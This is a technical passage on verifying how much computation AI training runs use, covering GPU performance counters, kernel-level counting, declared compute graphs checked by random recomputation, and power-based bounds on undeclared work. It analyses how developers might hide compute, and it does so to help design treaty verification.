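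Nvidia's tensor circuits also have a sparse mode for matrices in which two of every four neighbouring values are zero. In this mode they skip the zeros and can finish in half the time. Some advertised peak speeds include the skipped multiplications, so they are twice the "dense" peak that this section uses. A verifier who applied the doubled figure to ordinary dense work would get twice the true count. For sparse work, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a skipped multiplication counts. Pedersen and colleagues did not test this mode.

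Chips also perform some arithmetic that contributes nothing to the answer. A kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and computes each tile in full, padding with zeros any tile the matrix doesn't fill. For example, a matrix with 4,100 rows needs 17 tiles of 256 rows, so the chip computes 4,352 rows and does 6% more work than the matrix requires. Some kernels process tiles in groups. A kernel that processed them in pairs would need 18 tiles here, raising the extra work to 12%.

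Pedersen and colleagues measured the extra operations for square matrices with at least 4,096 rows. When the dimensions were multiples of 128, the extra operations averaged 2–3%, with a maximum of roughly 9%. When the dimensions were arbitrary, the average was about 5% and the maximum roughly 12%. The extra operations could exceed 50% for very small matrices, but such matrices are rare in large training runs.

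Recomputing intermediate results to save memory usually adds more operations. If a training program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips execute about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. For this reason, one of Nvidia's training runs had an MFU of 26% but an OFU of 34%. MFU rose to 33% once its formula included the repeated pass.

Suppose a training run requires 9 × 10²³ operations, just under the 10²⁴ ceiling in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The run repeats every forward pass, loses 3% to padding and uses only 8-bit numbers.

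| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Operations the mathematics requires | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| The same, plus repeated forward passes | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| All operations the chips execute, including padding | 1.24 × 10²⁴ |
| All executed operations, with each 8-bit operation counted as half | 6.2 × 10²³ |

The developer could truthfully declare 9 × 10²³ operations while an accurate hardware counter showed a total above the ceiling. An agreement that relies on counters should set its limit in hardware operations, because calculating model operations requires information about the program.

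A verifier who wrongly assumed 16-bit arithmetic would arrive at the last number in the table. This error is worse than those from padding or recomputation, which only raise the count above the model figure, because it can make the count too low. One safe option is to convert every active cycle at the rate of the chip's fastest format. This would prevent an undercount from assuming the wrong format, but on a GB200 it would overstate 16-bit work fourfold.

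### Counters on the owner's machine

All of this assumes that the reading is genuine. Nvidia's monitoring software runs on the server that contains the GPU, and only someone with administrator privileges can use the counters. An administrator can pause collection, for instance to make way for the developer profiler, and the software then returns blank values. On some chips, certain counters can't run at the same time, so the software samples them in turn and estimates the rest. These arrangements are reasonable for an owner monitoring its own machines.

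Nvidia's newer service for collecting such data across many machines doesn't change this. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the service relies on an agent, a small program on each enrolled machine. If the owner controls the machine, a remote verifier has no independent reason to believe what the agent sends.

Ansari compares three designs for metering operations on a chip and considers existing counters the weakest against an adversary. These counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Secure boot would make the firmware harder to replace, but a verifier would also have to trust everything between the counter and the signature.

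Confidential computing could help make the count trustworthy, because it lets a GPU protect its work from the server's owner and produce a signed attestation. But Nvidia says that the H100's full confidential mode disables all performance counters, because an attacker could use them for a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or activity.

Nvidia has a separate mode for developers to profile their programs, but warns that a GPU started in this mode will fail attestation. Its documentation is inconsistent about how much profiling the mode allows. The *Known Issues* list for Nvidia's developer profiler says the profiler doesn't support any confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also rule out profiling tools in a protected mode for several GPUs.

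An H100 owner can therefore have readable counters or a successful confidential-computing attestation, but not both. But the reason for disabling the counters doesn't necessarily prevent verification, because a guarantee processor could read them inside the enclosure without revealing the detailed values to anyone.

Counters need checking even when nobody has tampered with them, because two metrics with similar names may not measure the same thing. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a related set of Nvidia metrics and expected the utilisation of the processing blocks never to exceed that of the GPU as a whole. When it sometimes did, they went back to the definitions and noted that the number of cycles depends on the clock frequency.

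The word "tensor" has the same problem. A question on Nvidia's developer forum quotes the profiler's descriptions of two counters. One is for the "Tensor pipeline" and the other is for the "Tensor Core pipeline", and the two pipelines execute different instructions. A verifier who read only one counter could miss matrix work that the other records.

### What a counter for verification would need

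A suitable counter would keep a running total that software on the server can't pause or reset. It would count each number format separately, including integers, and identify sparse operations. This may require little new measuring equipment. Pedersen and colleagues used the developer profiler to read operation counts for specific formats, so the hardware already makes at least some of these distinctions.

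The connection to the guarantee processor also needs protection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that securing individual components is not enough if an attacker can interfere with the data passing between them, such as counter readings sent to a trusted environment. This favours putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator die rather than on the network card, because a reading would have to leave the chip to reach the card.

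A cautious verifier would treat any gap in the readings as time the chip spent at full speed in its fastest number format. For an H100 using 8-bit numbers, an hour without data would add 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to the total. Owners would gain nothing from a gap, but this rule would also penalise honest owners for faults.

Inspectors could test the counter by running work of a known size. Nvidia supplies a program that generates such loads, and its documentation shows an older A100 chip performing about 253 trillion FLOP per second at 93% tensor activity. Multiplying the A100's peak of 312 trillion by that activity gives 290 trillion, about 15% too much. A reduced clock rate could explain the difference, but the example doesn't include the clock rate. An inspector would need to record it or use a meter that counts active cycles directly.

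A simpler meter would count every clock cycle, whether or not the chip did any arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues report Petrie's argument that cycles are a good choice for a single measurement, because they are relatively easy to track and harder to tamper with. But a cycle count gives only an upper limit on the number of operations. In Nvidia's sample of 608 jobs, average utilisation was 25%, so assuming the peak 16-bit rate for every hour would have overstated the work about fourfold. That overestimate might be acceptable for a developer far below a regulatory limit. The cycle count could also serve as a check on a more detailed counter, since no chip can perform more operations than its cycles allow.

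Ansari describes Petrie's proposal to build metering into the chip itself. Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across the die, each of which would count down an allowance as the chip works. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors would be too few once designers add protection against electrical glitches and side-channel attacks. Even a larger block would be small next to the rest of the chip, but only the accelerator's manufacturer could add it.

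## Counting from the kernels a chip executes

A performance counter can show that a chip's tensor circuits were active without showing which number format they used or how large the matrices were. The commands that start the work contain both. For a matrix multiplication, the server's processor sends the accelerator a kernel, the sizes of the matrices, their addresses in memory and the number of parallel threads to run. A trusted component that received the same commands could calculate how many operations each kernel performs and add them up.

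As Petrie and Aarne point out, this works only if the verifier trusts the accelerator to execute the instructions it receives. The component also has to receive all of those instructions. An interlock on the network card would not receive them all, because the server's processor launches kernels without using the network. The card would have to read the commands from memory or rely on a protected program on the server to forward them.

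The kernel arrives as machine code, with no reliable label marking it as a matrix multiplication. The simplest solution is a table of kernels that auditors have examined. The component calculates a digest (a short fingerprint) of the code, looks it up in the table and applies the formula listed there. If the kernel isn't in the table, the component could refuse to run it, or count its operations at the chip's maximum rate for as long as it runs.

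### One layer, multiplication by multiplication

A simple transformer layer might process 4,096 tokens, each represented as a list of 4,096 numbers. It first multiplies these lists by three matrices of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value for every token. The attention step then compares each token's query with every token's key and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. It does this separately in 32 "heads", each handling 128 of the 4,096 numbers. Another matrix combines the heads, and a feed-forward network expands each list to 16,384 numbers and shrinks it back to 4,096.

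A kernel counter would apply 2mnk to each multiplication:

| Step | Matrices multiplied | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Three times: 4,096 × 4,096 by 4,096 × 4,096 | 412 billion |
| Comparing queries with keys | 32 times: 4,096 × 128 by 128 × 4,096 | 137 billion |
| Averaging the values | 32 times: 4,096 × 4,096 by 4,096 × 128 | 137 billion |
| Combining the heads | 4,096 × 4,096 by 4,096 × 4,096 | 137 billion |
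| Expanding | 4,096 × 4,096 by 4,096 × 16,384 | 550 billion |
| Shrinking | 4,096 × 16,384 by 16,384 × 4,096 | 550 billion |
| **Forward pass** | | **1.92 trillion** |

The attention rows agree with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives about 8.6 billion FLOPs for one head of this size.

For every multiplication by a parameter matrix, the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. For attention, it takes 2.5 times as many, according to *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), because the kernel recomputes some intermediate results. Training the layer on these tokens therefore takes about 5.9 trillion FLOPs. The 6ND rule gives 4.9 trillion because it leaves attention out.

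Attention makes up about 16% of the total here. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which counts operator by operator, reports 18.8% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters at the same text length. The steps outside matrix multiplication and attention take measurable time but involve very little arithmetic, so a kernel counter could estimate their operations roughly.

In attention, a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so an efficient kernel can skip nearly half of the comparisons. A formula that uses only the matrix sizes would include the skipped comparisons and roughly double the operation count for attention.

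### The same calculation in software

PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for AI, includes a tool called *FlopCounterMode* that counts this way. It intercepts each operation as a program runs and applies a formula based on the shapes of the operation's inputs. Debian's *flop_counter.py*, a packaged copy of the tool, replaces each tensor (an array of numbers) with its shape before applying the formula, so the tensor's values don't affect the count. An early version of the tool added 30 to 40 microseconds per operation, according to *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum.

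An operation without a formula adds zero to the count, unless PyTorch can break it down into operations that have one. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) describes adding formulas for operations that the tool missed or modelled poorly. Other counters have similar gaps. *SOLAR* (2026) tried two of them on 100 basic GPU problems. The counter fvcore counted operations in 57, returned zero for 40 and failed on three, while ptflops counted operations in 61, returned zero for 37 and failed on two. The zeros came from operations that work on one element at a time, which matter little in a large training run, but a verifier can't use a counter that records zero for operations it doesn't recognize.

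Tools can also differ in what they count. *RF-DETR* (2025) compared three counts for an image-recognition model called LW-DETR, all in the same units: the published figure was 16.6, a tool called CalFLOPs gave 22.9 and PyTorch's tool gave 31.8. The published figure is about half of PyTorch's, probably because LW-DETR's developers counted each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. A compute limit would have to specify the counting convention.

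PyTorch's tool runs inside the developer's own program, so it offers a verifier no security. It also counts only the operations the mathematics requires and leaves out the padding and other extra work that a compiled kernel performs. A trusted component could use the same formulas, but it would have to match them to the code that reaches the chip.

### Before the run or during it

Static counting works out the total before the program starts. This is possible for a model that passes every token through the same matrices a fixed number of times. The component could scan the whole program, count its operations and approve it, then check that the chip runs that program.

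Counting gets harder when the amount of work depends on the data. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose eight chips hold one expert each, and the model sends each of 4,096 tokens to a single expert. If the tokens are spread evenly, every chip processes 512. Before the run, a scan can show only that each chip will process between zero and 4,096 tokens. Adding the eight maximums would overstate the work eightfold. A verifier who needs only the combined total could still calculate it in advance, because each token goes to exactly one expert, but this wouldn't give the count for any one chip.

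Loops can be harder to count. A program might repeat a calculation until the error falls below some value, and nobody may know in advance how many repetitions that will take. No method can count the operations of every possible program in advance, because it would also have to determine whether each program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no general procedure can do. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

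Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much these theoretical limits matter for accelerators. The limits apply to arbitrary programs, which a verifier doesn't have to accept. It could require a framework that doesn't allow loops of unknown length, though developers would have to adapt their work to it.

Dynamic counting avoids the problem by recording operations as they happen. If a loop runs 37 times, the log contains 37 repetitions, so nobody has to predict when the loop will stop. The size of each multiplication is also known once the model has assigned its tokens to experts.

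However, the log has to be detailed enough. *FLAMIA* (2026), a set of attention kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, keeps its lists of work in the GPU's memory. The server can record a sequence of kernels once and replay it without exchanging information with the GPU about each kernel. A log of the server's commands therefore wouldn't include the work lists. The trusted component would also have to read them from the GPU's memory, or assume the largest amount of work the kernel could do.

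### Predicting the count of an unfamiliar kernel

Developers constantly write new kernels, so a table of approved ones would need frequent additions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on secure local hardware could review kernel logs without revealing them to anyone outside. Two studies have tested whether language models can count a kernel's operations without running it.

In *Counting Without Running*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) used 577 kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. They judged that the operations in 204 of them could be counted from the source code alone. The other 373 had features that can hide operations, such as branches that depend on stored data, special mathematical functions, calls to closed libraries, and division, which the chip carries out as a series of smaller steps.

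They had three OpenAI models estimate the number of single-precision (32-bit) and double-precision (64-bit) operations, then compared the estimates with measurements from Nvidia's profiler. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, made very small errors on kernels that used only one of these formats. On the 50 kernels that used both, their single-precision counts were off by an average factor of about three million. Nearly all of these kernels contained division, and double-precision division on an Nvidia chip includes a hidden single-precision step. The factor is so large because the models usually gave a single-precision count of zero. In a training run made up mostly of matrix multiplication, missing these steps would have little effect on the total.

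Language models estimate operation counts much more accurately when they are given the compiled code as well as the source code. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 179 combinations of kernel, code version, programming system and GPU. GPT-5.6 Sol came within a factor of 1.2 of the measured operation count in 16% of attempts with source code alone, and in 88% when it also had the compiled instructions. The other two models did worse, and the lowest result with compiled code was 59%. Some misses came from differences in counting conventions, including how to treat the hidden steps of division.

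These results are good enough to help an auditor decide which kernels to examine, but not to produce a signed total. The tests covered five families of kernels, none of them ordinary large matrix multiplications, and nobody had written the kernels to mislead the models. Bolet and colleagues also didn't compare the models with dedicated counting programs, which might do better.

They excluded one kernel because its operation count varied by 37% between Nvidia GPUs, even with the same source code and input. Its threads competed to update the same memory and retried when they collided. Analyzing the code alone cannot give an exact count for such a kernel.

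A typical GPT-5.6 Sol query with compiled code took 1.3 minutes and cost 22 cents. Analysing every launch this way would be far too slow, but a training run uses the same kernels repeatedly, so the model would need to analyse each kernel only once.

### Declaring the work and checking a sample

If the verifier doesn't trust the accelerator to run its kernels faithfully, the developer can declare the intended result of each operation and let the guarantee processor check it. Petrie and Aarne call this compute graph declaration. For example, the developer might declare that the chip will multiply the matrix in one block of memory by the matrix in another and store the product in a third, using 16-bit numbers. Together, the declarations form a graph that shows how the computer produced each block of data. The developer could submit the whole graph beforehand or declare each operation as it happens.

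The declaration doesn't have to explain how the kernel does the multiplication, so it can be much simpler than the kernel's code. Petrie and Aarne think a fairly small library of operations might be enough, since accelerators are so specialised. They estimate that creating the declaration language and checking system would take about 20 person-years, and that building tools to translate existing kernels would take about four more.

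To check a declaration, the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result. One entry in the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices depends on one row and one column, so recomputing it takes 8,192 operations, compared with 137 billion for the whole product. Recomputing 500 entries would take about one 33,000th of the operations needed for the whole product.

Suppose a fraction f of the results doesn't match the declarations, and the processor checks k results chosen independently at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a correct result, so the probability of finding at least one false result is:

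detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Fraction falsified | Chance of detection with 500 checks | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 44 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 4,603 |

At ten checks per second, a processor would reach 500 in under a minute, so a long run gives a verifier many chances to detect even a small fraction of false results. The processor should choose operations to check with probability proportional to their declared size, because otherwise one very large false multiplication could be hard to find among thousands of small genuine ones.

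The formula also assumes that the owner can't predict which results the processor will check, and that the processor reads the real contents of memory. Accelerators reuse memory quickly and run many operations at once, so the inputs may be gone before the check begins, but waiting for every check would slow down training. Petrie and Aarne leave the exact timing of the checks to future research.

### When correct answers differ

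Two correct calculations can give slightly different results because computers round floating-point numbers. If a machine that keeps four significant digits adds 1 to 10,000 ten times, it rounds back to 10,000 every time. If it adds the ten ones together first, it gets 10,010. Accelerators split long sums among many threads, and a guarantee processor would probably add the numbers in a different order.

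It would therefore have to accept small differences. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) compared two attention kernels with a more precise reference calculation and allowed an error of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the reference value. If the reference value was 2, a kernel's answer could be anywhere from 1.97 to 2.03.

Some training methods also round up or down at random. The kernels in *FLAMIA* keep the seeds for this random rounding in the GPU's memory, and a checker would need them to reproduce the result exactly. Without the seeds, the checker would have to allow a larger difference between its result and the original.

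A wide tolerance weakens the check. If each check caught a false result only half the time, 500 checks would detect 1% falsification with a probability of 92%, down from 99.3%. Narrowing the tolerance causes more false alarms. If 100,000 accelerators each performed ten checks per second, and one correct result in a million fell outside the limit, the cluster would raise about one false alarm per second. Verifiers would have to look for repeated failures rather than treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating.

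### Work that nobody declared

Recomputation can show that a chip did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else. Suppose a developer declares 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for one hour on an H100, and every check succeeds. At its peak 16-bit rate, the chip could have performed about 3.6 × 10¹⁸. The remaining 2.6 × 10¹⁸ might reflect idle time or another workload that the developer didn't declare.

Developers near a limit on training compute have a reason to declare too few operations rather than too many. An upper bound on the total therefore matters more than a lower bound for enforcing the limit, and a verifier needs a separate measurement to get one. The chip's performance counters could provide that measurement if they are trustworthy. For example, if the declared operations accounted for 95% of the tensor circuits' active cycles, at most 5% of those cycles could have gone to undeclared work.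 Power readings might also reveal unexplained activity.

Kernel scanning doesn't have this gap if the trusted component receives every kernel and the accelerator runs nothing else. But those are strong conditions, and compute graph declaration is mainly useful when a verifier doubts that they hold.

### The size of a full record

As a rough estimate, Petrie and Aarne suppose that each accelerator runs ten kernels per second and that describing each kernel takes 1 kilobyte. One accelerator would then produce 10 kilobytes of log per second, or about 57 gigabytes over a 66-day run. A device could store that much, but the logs have to be combined, because the history of a model's parameters soon includes the work of every chip in the cluster. With 100,000 accelerators, the combined log grows by 1 gigabyte per second and reaches 5.7 petabytes (5.7 million gigabytes) in 66 days. Each device would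 need its own copy to have the full history of its data. With a million accelerators, the log would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write.

Ten kernels per second looks low for training. If attention takes one kernel in each direction, the layer in the earlier example needs about 20 large kernels for its forward and backward passes. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, these would take roughly 15 milliseconds, so the chip would run about 1,350 kernels per second. Larger matrices would reduce the rate, and the log entry for a repeated kernel could be much smaller than a kilobyte. Still, a full record could easily be many times larger than Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

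A running count avoids most of this. After each kernel, the device adds the new operations to its total and can discard the kernel's description. The total takes up the same amount of storage whether the chip has run a thousand kernels or a billion, so devices can send their counts along with their data. But nobody can recheck a total once the record behind it is gone. Each device could keep a detailed log for a limited time and share only the count, so that an auditor could investigate a suspicious total without every other device having to store the evidence.

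## Estimating operations from power

A power meter might reveal undeclared work, because every operation uses some energy. Recomputing samples of the declared work can't do this. The meter can also be placed on the machine's power cable, so its readings would reach the verifier without passing through the owner's chips or software. However, the energy used per operation varies widely, and the owner controls most of the factors that affect it.

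### From watts to operations

An accelerator draws some power when it is idle and more when it calculates. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe this with a simple model:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts and F is the number of operations per second. The energy per operation is r, often around a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule). P₀ is the overhead, the power used for everything except arithmetic, such as leakage current and cooling.

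Suppose a chip draws 280 watts, of which 80 are overhead and 200 go to arithmetic. If each operation uses 1 picojoule, the chip performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and if each uses 2 picojoules, it performs half as many. The meter shows 280 watts in both cases, so a more accurate meter wouldn't distinguish them.

Most of the energy for arithmetic goes into switching. Whenever a bit in the circuit changes between 0 and 1, the circuit charges or discharges a tiny capacitor, using energy proportional to the square of the supply voltage. So r depends on the voltage and on how much switching each operation causes. Clock speed affects r only indirectly, because chips usually raise their voltage to run faster. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock raises the switching power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion, so r stays the same.

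The meter responds to hardware operations, including those for padding and repeated forward passes. Integer arithmetic also uses energy, so Kimpson and colleagues count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, whatever the number format.

They measured how far three factors could move r on an Nvidia A100, and estimated a fourth:

| Factor | Change in energy per operation | Range covered |
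|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 times | All zeros to patterns that change as many bits as possible |
| Location of the data | 1.04 times | On-chip cache to the chip's main memory |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (assumed) | 10% below normal to 10% above |

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used to multiply matrices with 2,048 rows in 60 combinations of format, values and data location. Energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a factor of about 25. The computing platform didn't let them control the clock, so they calculated the effect of voltage from physics as a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

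The values affect power even though the chip performs the same multiplications, because multiplying by zero over and over leaves most bits unchanged. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had already found that an A100's power could vary by up to 67% for the same 64-bit matrix multiplication. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the version that drew more power also ran about 4% slower. Together, those figures imply about 1.74 times as much energy per operation, which is close to the newer result. The same review cites a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues, who found that power changed by nearly 40% when they varied the data.

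Data location has little effect on the energy used by large matrix multiplications, which use each number many times after fetching it. In other computations, moving data takes a far larger share of the energy. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, trained models on six types of GPU with different batch sizes (the number of text samples the chip processes together). With one sample at a time, the chips ran at less than 1.3% of their peak speed but still drew about 60% as much power as with 128 samples.

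### What a meter can't rule out

To enforce a compute limit, a verifier needs to know how much undeclared work could be consistent with a meter reading. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate, that nobody can forge its readings, and that the declared work took place. A verifier would have to confirm the last of these separately, for example by recomputing samples. The developer controls everything else, including the data, the clock, the chip's idle state and the format of any hidden work.

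The verifier raises an alarm if the chip used more energy than the declared operations and overhead could need. That energy can vary, so the verifier has to allow for the highest amount. If the operations and overhead actually used less, the difference could have powered hidden operations. Dividing this difference by the energy each hidden operation uses gives the largest number of hidden operations consistent with the energy reading.

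Time sets another limit, because hidden work has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. The bound is the smaller of the two limits:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

Here β is the amount of hidden work, measured in "machines". One machine is the number of operations the chip could perform during the period at its peak speed in the declared format. The share of that capacity taken up by declared work is h. The other three quantities are:

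- s, the uncertainty in the cost of a declared operation, divided by the cost of a hidden one;
- b, the hidden work that the uncertainty in the overhead could power, in machines;
- γ, the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared format.

In the main case, the developer declares 16-bit work and the verifier can confirm the format. Each declared operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values in the matrices.

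To find the uncertainty in the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues measured the A100's power draw in five idle states, from cold to just after heavy work. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, a spread of 33.3 watts. Allowing for a 5% meter error at each end widened the spread to 41.2 watts.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, researchers filled ten-second periods with a fixed amount of declared work, added different amounts of 8-bit work, and recorded how much the total energy rose. Each extra operation used about 0.53 picojoules, and they adopted the lower confidence limit of 0.51. The figure is low partly because it excludes the idle power the chip would have drawn anyway, and also because the extra work consisted of multiplying zeros.

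An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and twice as many in 8-bit, which gives:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 ÷ 159 = 0.26

γ = 2

| Declared share of capacity (h) | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Bound, in machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
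| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

More declared work means more uncertainty about energy but less free time. The bound is highest where the two limits meet, at h = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2), or 42%. At that point, uncertainty about the declared work leaves about 143 watts unexplained and the overhead adds 41. At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 watts can power 3.6 × 10¹⁴ hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. (The result can exceed one machine because 8-bit work runs at up to twice the speed.)

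Over an hour, one machine accounts for about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. A developer could declare 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the meter reading would still be consistent with another 1.3 × 10¹⁸, so the true total might be almost four times the declared one.

### How much a real chip could hide

The 1.16 bound combines the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for undeclared work. A real chip may not be able to achieve all three at once. To find out how much of the bound was attainable, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with nearly equal energy use. One run in each pair performed only the declared work, on data that made it use more energy. The other used less energy for the same number of declared operations and also performed undeclared 8-bit work.

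The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test was 0.41 machines, when declared work took up 21.6% of capacity. Declared operations were then only about a third of the total. The formula allows up to 0.72 machines of undeclared work at the same level of use, so the test reached a bit more than half of the theoretical maximum. When declared work took up more than about 24% of capacity, the chip was too slow to fit both declared and undeclared work into the period.

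For this A100, the most a power meter could miss is between 0.41 and 1.16 machines' worth of operations. However, the hidden operations in the test used about 0.54 picojoules each, almost the same as multiplying zeros. The result shows that a meter can miss that many operations, but not that a developer could have done the same amount of useful training undetected.

### What extra information buys

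The bound falls quickly if the verifier knows more. Kimpson and colleagues add conditions one at a time, and each figure depends on all the conditions above it:

| Added condition | Bound, in machines |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier repeats the declared work at a known clock speed and data location, and its cost agrees to within 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
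| Hidden work costs at least as much as the cheaper of two transformer blocks they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed warm, with its working data loaded, throughout the period | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work removes most of the uncertainty about how much energy it used, because the verifier uses the same data. This works only if the verifier also knows the original run's clock speed. Otherwise that run might have used a different voltage, and the bound would stay at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no currently deployable way to establish the clock speed, but they suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chip's radio emissions. They give no figure for a verifier who knows only the clock speed and data location, because they couldn't vary the clock speed in their experiments.

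The 0.05 picojoules is an assumption. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. If the verifier's hardware came from a different manufacturer and differed by 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

The fall to 0.071 comes from replacing multiplication by zero with more realistic work. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, converted its main matrix multiplications to 8-bit and ran it on real text. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the figure for multiplication by zero, so the same spare energy could power only about a fifth as many hidden operations. They warn that other useful work might use less energy per operation.

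This condition matters a lot even without the previous one. Putting 2.53 picojoules into the formula while keeping the original range for declared work gives a bound of about 0.40. A verifier who could justify that energy figure for hidden work would gain almost as much from it as from repeating all the declared work.

The last condition rules out the overhead of a cold chip, which narrows the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. A trusted device that reported the overhead directly could reduce the final figure to 0.030.

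Another way to lower the bound is to assume that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, on the grounds that nobody could train a competitive frontier model in 8-bit integers. That would reduce the bound of 1.16 to 0.66 and the bound of 0.34 to 0.23. Training methods change often, so the assumption would be risky to write into a treaty.

All of these numbers come from one model of GPU. A developer who could vary the clock freely might exceed even the 1.16 bound, because the energy measurements cover only a narrow range of clock speeds. The experiments used the A100's built-in energy counter. A meter on the power cable would include losses in the power supply and possibly cooling, which would add to the uncertainty about overhead. Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the bound to a whole data centre, where the developer could also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

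### Estimates when nobody is cheating

Power gives much better estimates when the developer cooperates. In 2026 a researcher built an estimator for two connected Nvidia V100 GPUs, using 88 configurations of a small program that imitated language-model training. The configurations varied in model width and depth, text length, batch size and other settings, but all used 16-bit numbers.

The researcher fitted the estimator on two-thirds of the configurations, relating its readings to the number of operations. The researcher then tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The correct counts came from PyTorch's FLOP counter, so the estimator was fitted to model operations rather than hardware operations.

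A simple formula that used only power had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the GPUs raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all the readings did best, with a median error of 10.4%.

The researcher then tried to mislead the estimator without interfering with its readings or using more than twice the normal GPU time. The strongest setting raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. The neural network, which had been the most accurate on ordinary runs, was the easiest to mislead. The same person worked on both the estimator and the attempts to mislead it, so a separate team with more time might have found larger errors.

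An earlier version of the estimator ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia GPU. Its error averaged 4.5% across 21 configurations, all using 32-bit arithmetic, and it had almost no overall bias. But 59% of the random divisions included at least one estimate off by more than 10%. The researcher did not test this version against an uncooperative developer.

Enskat and Wiesner found a similar pattern across almost 3,000 training runs. They predicted power from utilisation, the reverse of what a verifier needs. Fitting one straight line for each GPU model gave an average error of around 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to around 1%, about as low as the variation between repeated measurements allows.

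Their result for the A100 roughly agrees with the energy costs in the bound. Each additional percentage point of utilisation added 4.49 watts. For 16-bit work, that comes to about 1.4 picojoules per operation, inside the range of 1.10 to 2.19 that Kimpson and colleagues measured. (The line also includes runs in a slower format, so the match is only approximate.)

A verifier would have to use such a line in reverse, estimating operations from power, which makes the percentage errors larger. Suppose a chip draws 250 watts, including 70 watts of overhead. A 10% error in the predicted power is 25 watts, or about 14% of the 180 watts used for arithmetic.

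### A small average error and a wide bound

An average error of 10% is consistent with a bound of more than one machine because the average describes ordinary training runs, similar to the ones used to set up the estimator. In such runs the number format is known, the matrices contain typical values and the developer has no reason to make the energy use unusual. So r stays fairly close to one value for each chip and format, and dividing by that value works well.

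The bound covers the case where the developer chooses conditions to make the count as misleading as possible. For example, ordinary 16-bit runs on an A100 might all use between 1.5 and 1.8 picojoules per operation. An estimator that assumed 1.65 would be wrong by 10% at most. But the chip can also run 16-bit work at 1.10 picojoules per operation and add 8-bit operations that use about half as much energy each. Testing more ordinary runs wouldn't reveal this, because none of them would use that combination.

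The two results also look further apart than they are because the V100 estimator's error is a percentage of the true count, while the bound is a fraction of the chip's capacity. When declared work takes up 42% of capacity and another 1.16 machines' worth is hidden, the declared figure is 73% below the true total. In the run with 0.41 hidden machines, it was about 65% below. The V100 estimator's worst result was only 41% below, but its test put much tighter limits on what the developer could do, including a fixed number format.

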